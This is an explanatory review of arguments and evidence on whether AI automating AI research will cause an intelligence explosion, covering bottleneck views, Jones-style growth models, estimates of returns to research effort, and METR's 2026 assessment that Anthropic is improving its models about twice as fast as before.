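AI could help institutions as well as laboratories. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic deliberation, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that AI forecasts could warn governments of attacks. Rapid progress might also push politicians to act sooner. But some delays serve a purpose. Although a model can draft a law in minutes, the public still needs time to read it, object to it and vote.

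Society can also slow AI down. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would limit growth that depends on new hardware, but it would do much less to stop an intelligence explosion driven by better software, which could run on chips that companies already own.

Chan and colleagues concede that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it does so generally, which would give people more time to respond. Superhuman ability in mathematics threatens few people directly, but in computer security it would make one of the dangers arrive sooner.

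Slow experiments, supply chains and regulation could also give society more time to build defences. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that no amount of intelligence can remove the delays in empirical research. Such delays would slow the development of new weapons as well as new medicines. They offer the most protection against weapons that need new materials or factories, and the least against cyberattacks and manipulation, which need only computers.

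## The view that bottlenecks will keep the speed-up modest

Many people who expect AI to change the world greatly doubt it will do so quickly. They think some parts of AI research are hard to automate, and that hospitals, companies and governments will need decades to make use of better AI. Their argument is about bottlenecks, the steps that do not speed up and so limit the speed of the whole process.

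### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as other general-purpose technologies did, with people remaining in control of it.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes the invention of new methods, the development of products, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay illustrate these stages with programming. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals make simple apps with the editor during early adoption, and adaptation might eventually bring extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic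 control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the failure to modernise it is very costly.

Access to a technology can therefore spread much faster than its use. The slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change can remove some barriers quickly, although laws and institutions are harder to change.

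AI may also speed up parts of a job that were not delaying it. Narayanan and Kapoor find that earlier software has often already made those parts fast, while regulation and other outside constraints cause the remaining delays. In competitive fields such as legal services, rivals may use the time they save to outdo one another, with little benefit to society.

The original essay barely discusses recursive self-improvement because, according to the guide, an AI system cannot remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. *Lab vs. Life*, on the blog Second Thoughts, takes the essay to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is widely deployed. This is doubtful for AI research, because a developer can use a new model to help develop its successor before hospitals or ministries adopt it. *Lab vs. Life* also suggests that a superhuman programmer might have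 general skills, such as planning, that would let it advance in other fields with little feedback. Slow adoption is a better reason to expect slow effects on society than to expect slow progress in AI.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the automated work took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

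Making the automated part another ten times faster would save less than a day, while halving the slow part would save ten days and raise the speed-up to about 9.3. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research unless one also knows how much of the researchers' time went into programming.

Amdahl's law assumes that every step remains necessary. Economists allow one input to partly replace another, but if the inputs are poor substitutes, the scarcest one limits the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones's argument that if the compute for running AI researchers grows much faster than human labour, each addition of compute becomes less valuable.

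The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input replaces another. At zero, the two work like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At one or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. A simple formula for research that needs thinking (T) and experiments (E) in equal measure is:

output = (½ T^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

If the elasticity is 0.7 and the amount of experimentation stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises output about 3.7-fold, and no amount of thinking can raise it much beyond fivefold.

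The elasticity of 0.7 comes from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI (2025) cite in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that at this value, a loop that relied on software alone would stall before it made AI ten times as efficient. They also point out that programming libraries and laboratory equipment have automated a lot of research without an explosion of progress. However, they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and manufacturing may be a poor guide to it. If the true value is one or more, there is no such ceiling.

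### Losses inside the laboratory

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is becoming central to developing better AI but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. An intelligence explosion would require a loop that runs by itself, brings larger gains each time and loses no efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

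One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test, while a frontier model has to do many things well. A change that improves one ability can damage another. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement about "AutoML", automated methods for designing neural networks, during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but says these methods never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace the best researchers soon.

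Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some researchers can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. AI managers could come up with some of the tasks, though Lambert expects them to have the same problem, since similar models tend to produce similar ideas. Companies also have to decide who gets scarce compute. Lambert thinks this slows progress slightly, but it makes him doubt that anyone will give AI full control of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

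Narayanan makes a related argument about human work in a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures. He predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that people will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to define. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have benefited.

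Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term refers to. Something has to choose the problems a model trains on and judge which results are better. If people do this, the "self" that improves is a company, including its staff, models and chips, rather than a model alone. If a model does it with no outside input, Salvaggio expects the system to amplify what it already contains, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and its choices to become more and more alike.

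He does not consider the problem unsolvable. The problem also matters less if the "self" is a whole company, which includes its people. Acceleration could then sustain itself if a fixed group of researchers could give enough direction to ever larger numbers of agents. Lambert's doubts about managing hundreds of agents are therefore a more direct objection than the question of what to call the "self".

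### Ordinary work before research

Erdil and Barnett also dispute the importance of research to economic growth. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about a fifth of this growth (roughly 0.4 percentage points) to public and private research and development, about half to investment in capital such as machines and buildings, and much of the rest to better management, practice and the spread of knowledge. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so they expect AI to create more value by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research.

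They think this will happen before AI can fully replace researchers. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a standard description of a medical scientist's job needed only abstract reasoning. Others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or using laboratory instruments. An AI system that could do all these tasks could probably do most other jobs too.

They are gradualist more about how the change would unfold than about how large it would be. They think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. But the public would see large waves of job losses before explosive progress in medicine or technology, giving society a warning it would not get from a sudden breakthrough inside an AI laboratory.

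### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Bottlenecks move from one task to another, and AI can sometimes remove them. Anthropic describes how its staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents edit entire files, after which checking the code became a bottleneck. In Amdahl's example, if AI raises the automated share of the work from 80% to 95%, the speed-up jumps from 4.8 times to about 17 times. Progress could therefore look modest until AI can do the last few tasks. Cunningham and colleagues note that if AI raises economic output, the extra income can also ease bottlenecks by paying for more compute and data.

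Narayanan's position is partly a recommendation. He does not want companies to remove every human bottleneck, because he thinks these bottlenecks keep people in control, and he suggests regulating fully closed loops of self-improvement. A company under pressure from rivals might remove people from the loop even if it then understood less of its own research, so human bottlenecks may last only if rules protect them.

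Even the speed-ups that sceptics allow could be large. At five times today's pace, five years of AI progress would take one year, which is close to what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Noah Smith says he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but he still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

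Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made technical predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor call "eerily accurate", but his predictions about society were largely wrong. This record is a reason to distrust both predictions that AI abilities will soon stall and predictions that society will change as quickly as those abilities do.

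### Which claims survived 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. By August 2026, AI was doing so much of Anthropic's research that this claim is now hard to defend unless it refers only to full automation. They had conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in July 2026, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He took that possibility seriously, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

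Events have also weakened Erdil and Barnett's expectation that ordinary jobs would change first. Narayanan told the same audience that software engineers and AI researchers had needed to adapt before other professions. Those jobs need no toxic materials or tissue samples, so the prediction may still hold for laboratory science. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI help had substantially accelerated Anthropic's progress, whereas Erdil and Barnett had described the benefits of automating programming as marginal.

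Agents were also thought to be weak at long projects. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, by Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, criticised Google for withholding the code and the instructions. The critics still accepted that there was growing evidence that agents could work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

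The claim about slow adoption has held up better. Lambert, in a separate piece on AI's public reception, places AI in the first five years of a 50-year diffusion. In spring 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson, who rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's risks, agreed with them that AI's effects on jobs had so far been slow. But early data cannot settle whether the effects will stay slow. *AI is not normal technology* argues that they may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model also predicts a slow start.

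The limits on compute and data are also still disputed. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 survey of reactions to Anthropic's figures, quotes Barnett as still citing both as obstacles.

Slow adoption gives less protection against deliberate harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can do damage without going through organisational adoption. A hospital may have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new AI system, while a criminal needs only access to it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their confidence about misuse on a separate argument, that societies can strengthen their defences, and they criticise governments for investing too little in doing so.

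## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Even if AI could do every part of AI research, progress might still slow down. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. But every gain in efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Growth models, most of them borrowed from economics, compare the strength of these two effects.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. If instead the second doubling takes three papers, and the number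 needed keeps rising by half each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles every time.

### The condition for speeding up

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

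dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

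Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which A rises in a given time:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation of this form for technology in general, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute, C. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same compute runs twice as many researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives:

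growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since δ and C are fixed, only the last term changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress speeds itself up when r is above 1. The growth rate stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means each doubling of research effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort.

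A high r does not cause an explosion by itself. Eth and Davidson cite estimates of r of about 5 to 7 for computer hardware, though they think these may be somewhat too high. Hardware progress did not explode because chips did not design their own successors, so people had to supply the extra research effort.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, but their other values are not comparable. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the usual r is 2 and Ord's is 1.3.

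### Two worked cases

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency, A, takes six months. In the first case below, λ − β is 0.3, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, and the next doubling takes 1/1.23, or 0.81, times as long. In the second case, λ − β is −0.2, so each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 0.75 |
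| First three doublings | 6, 4.9 and 4.0 months | 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 28 months | 121 months |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would take less than 32 months in total. The equation therefore implies infinite efficiency by then. In reality, r would have to fall as algorithms approached the best that the hardware allows.

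Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, roughly a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in early 2025. They infer that AI training could become far more efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation, which it equates to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

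Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They consider this roughly similar to the recent yearly improvement in frontier AI from software and hardware together. A developer that stopped adding chips when it reached full automation might therefore see no slowdown for about a year.

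### Generation time

Jones's equation models progress as continuous, with each tiny improvement immediately helping to produce the next. But AI developers work in rounds, because they have to finish a better system before they can use it. Ord shows that working in rounds changes the conditions under which a mathematical singularity, meaning growth to infinity in finite time, is possible.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total by then is finite too. A singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Chalmers's speed explosion meets this condition because each round takes half as long as the last. But if the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total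 time grows without limit.

Whether self-improvement leads to a singularity, meaning infinite capability in finite time, depends much more on the length of each round than on the size of each improvement. If rounds shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, adding the same amount in each round is sufficient. If every round takes the same time, capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. For example, a system that starts at 2 and adds the square of its current level each round goes to 6, 42 and then 1,806, which is faster than exponential growth but still finite at every date. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², does reach infinity in finite time.

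Rising growth rates do not show that a singularity is coming. If AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but never become infinite. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely than a singularity. He suggests that growth could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the rounds of improvement, settle into a very fast exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. On this account, the first worked case would stop speeding up well before month 32.

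Eth and Davidson had already considered whether long training runs would prevent an explosion. A developer whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to make the next run a third as long, and the rest to train a better model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also improve models, so the loop needs an r comfortably above 1. The argument also fails once runs reach their shortest practical length.

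Some rounds of self-improvement are already very short. Ord points out that an AI system can redesign its own scaffolding (the surrounding software that gives a model tools and instructions) in seconds, while better training methods take months and new chip-making machines take decades. He expects the fastest rounds to stop producing improvements soon if the model itself stays the same.

### More researchers or better ones

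The formula L = C × A measures the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says a proper model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He regards the existing models as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could choose to make themselves more intelligent as well as cheaper to run.

Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius. If so, gains in ability could be worth more than the formula allows. But it is hard to say how much more research a smarter system does, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

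*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in efficiency and capability separately. One parameter describes how much improvements in technology increase the research that AI can do with each unit of compute. The other describes how quickly they shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so running more copies of an AI cannot make up for work that still needs a person. The model therefore includes a labour bottleneck, but it leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training.

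### Estimates of r from past research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. It uses the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compares growth in that number with estimates of how quickly algorithms became more efficient.

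The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, with lower bounds of 0.73 in one field and 0.38 in another. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues use these results to calculate how quickly fully automated research could speed up. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The calculation assumes that r stays the same and nothing else becomes a bottleneck.

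A λ of 1.40 is implausible, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope the ratio of the exponents is still about right even though the data are too poor to estimate each one separately. However, the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. With the same r of about 1.4 and a more plausible λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of a year and a half.

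However, the calculation starts at today's pace, which may be too slow. Eth and Davidson expect progress to jump at full automation, when a developer can use far more AI researchers than it has human ones. They speculate that a six-month doubling time might fall to one or two months before any further acceleration.

Eth and Davidson also give a higher range for r, about 1 to 4. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and consider estimates for other kinds of software, which run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities, which might double it again. Adjusting r upward for both is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is largely guesswork.

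Estimates of r based on paper counts may be too low or too high. Language models use the residual connection, an important design feature borrowed from computer vision, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the effort behind their progress. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r. But compute also grew rapidly throughout the period. If that growth made some of the discoveries possible, the estimates attribute too much of the progress to researchers, and r would be lower once compute stopped growing.

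Also, the estimates track the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. This difference may not matter much, since in image recognition, the efficiency of training models doubled every 16 months and the efficiency of running them every 15.

### Compute for experiments

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, which counts compute for experiments as well as labour, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs by their share of spending gives an r of just under 1.

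Even that figure holds only if both inputs keep growing. In a loop driven by software alone, AI adds labour but no chips. If a company could partly replace experiments with more thinking, and two-thirds of its research output came from compute, r would fall to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill find that this correction lowers all their estimates below 1, with the highest central estimate falling from 1.9 to about 0.6.

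The size of the correction depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. Dividing by three is right for an elasticity of exactly 1. If the elasticity is above 1, the correction eventually disappears, and if it is below 1, fixed compute caps the pace of progress whatever the value of r.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research. They fitted two versions of a model to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first, labour and compute were substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. The second assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of frontier models, and in that version labour and compute were complements, with an elasticity below 1. The conclusion therefore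 depends on whether small experiments are still informative when frontier models become much larger.

Better algorithms do not automatically solve this problem. They reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but they also let developers train a more capable frontier model. If a useful experiment has to use a fixed fraction of the frontier run's compute, developers can still run only the same number of experiments. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and test.

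Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing runs early and concentrate on methods that need little compute. Even so, they lower their estimate of r to between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant and people do not intervene.

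Even if the speed of software progress has a ceiling, the ceiling can be high enough to allow an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under this formula, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. Progress could not keep accelerating beyond that, but a decade of progress at today's pace would take about four months.

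### Compute and data for training

The chips needed for the final training run may also limit recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms for this run improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many discoveries seem to help only in large runs. If that is unavoidable, automated researchers could invent excellent algorithms that a company lacks the chips to use.

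It may instead reflect what researchers had reason to look for. While companies kept buying more chips, they wanted methods that worked well at larger scales. A company with fixed compute would have its AI researchers look for methods that get more out of the chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how academic laboratories already work with small budgets.

Some of the gains may come in spurts. If training needs two processes and AI can speed up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the training time, as in Amdahl's law. Other improvements are close to their limit from the start. For example, a program that already gets half of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

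Data is a further constraint. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can produce their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in much of AI research, so a shortage of text might not stop the self-improvement loop. The shortage could still hold back abilities that AI can learn only from slow feedback in the physical world.

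Some researchers think most of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data. If so, past progress is weaker evidence of how far better algorithms alone can go. Ho and Whitfill say this could make an explosion less likely, but not impossible, since AI can also filter data and design new problems to train on.

### Whether the loop sustains itself now

All the estimates so far concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research effort, the increase in research effort from each gain in AI capability, and the increase in capability from each gain in algorithmic efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

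The first quantity is set to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to have tripled every year. The third comes from the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For AI progress to sustain its own pace, a seven-point gain would have to triple research effort, which means raising research productivity by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

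When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported a roughly fourfold uplift. The observed rise is therefore about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, uplift would have had to rise around tenfold over the same 16 points.

This estimate is rough and probably too high. The fourfold figure is the staff's own assessment, collected for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Uplift on people's tasks is also larger than the gain in research as a whole, because research needs compute as well as labour. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each further point is rising.

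The result is consistent with an r above 1. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI does all the research work, so doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency today raises research productivity by less than half. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

The threshold is also very sensitive to how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain but list several other estimates. Some cover only the main training run, while the higher ones cover all of AI software. Changing this one number and leaving the rest of their calculation alone gives the following results:

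| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, even a 9% gain would be enough for the loop to be sustaining itself already. Faster growth in research effort would lower r. In July 2026, OpenAI said the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much more than threefold a year, r is lower than the calculation assumes.

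In a July 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate also leaves out the extra chips that income from better models can buy.

### Company data that would settle r

AI companies have most of the missing figures. To calculate the growth of algorithmic efficiency, researchers need to know how much compute companies have used to train their models since 2024. To calculate the growth of research effort, they need each company's yearly figures for research staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, and its spending on each. Outsiders estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what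 companies spend on running AI for research.

These figures would give a much better estimate of r for the recent past, when compute was growing. To find out what happens when compute stops growing, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra researchers to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

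Ord proposes that companies also report their generation times. He warns that measurements over a limited period cannot prove whether an explosion will happen, because returns can change later. If r is close to 1, a small error in the data could change the prediction from a fizzle to an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Such experiments would help show which of Whitfill and Wu's two models is closer to the truth. Testing an algorithm at full scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model, so very few organisations could do it.

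## Measured speed-up inside AI companies

Growth models require an estimate of how much faster AI makes research at a frontier developer, and until autumn 2026 outsiders mostly had to guess. The best estimate so far comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish their own figures, but most of these count the work AI does, which is easier to measure than the resulting progress.

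### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Some of the scores were for unreleased models, but METR did not request or receive access to them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI to analyse the data.

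The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in each model's score, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores, such as different assumptions about how hard the test problems are, give values from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these analyses fit the data about equally well.

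The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. In that case, their scores would be misleading, and 1.9 could still be about right for Anthropic.

METR's overall conclusion also draws on evidence METR could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and may not hold for messier work.

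METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

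AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". The speed-up METR measured therefore comes mostly from people working with AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

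Outsiders can see the AECI scores and draw their own trend lines, but the redactions hide METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI and for finding no bottlenecks. Those two findings matter most for predicting what happens next. Full publication might not have settled the argument, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had some control over what METR could examine, but not over METR's methods or conclusions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It added that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions.

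Some evidence suggests that METR was not looking for a dramatic result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Other explanations for the faster rise

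A single large improvement can look like a lasting acceleration when there are only a few models to compare. Anthropic's public models alone gave an estimate of about 1.7, but a single jump when the company introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, could have explained their scores. Mowshowitz argues that newer, unreleased models rule out this explanation because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

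A mixture of the two is also possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. If so, AI may still have accelerated research, but part of the past year's gain came from a jump that Anthropic cannot simply repeat.

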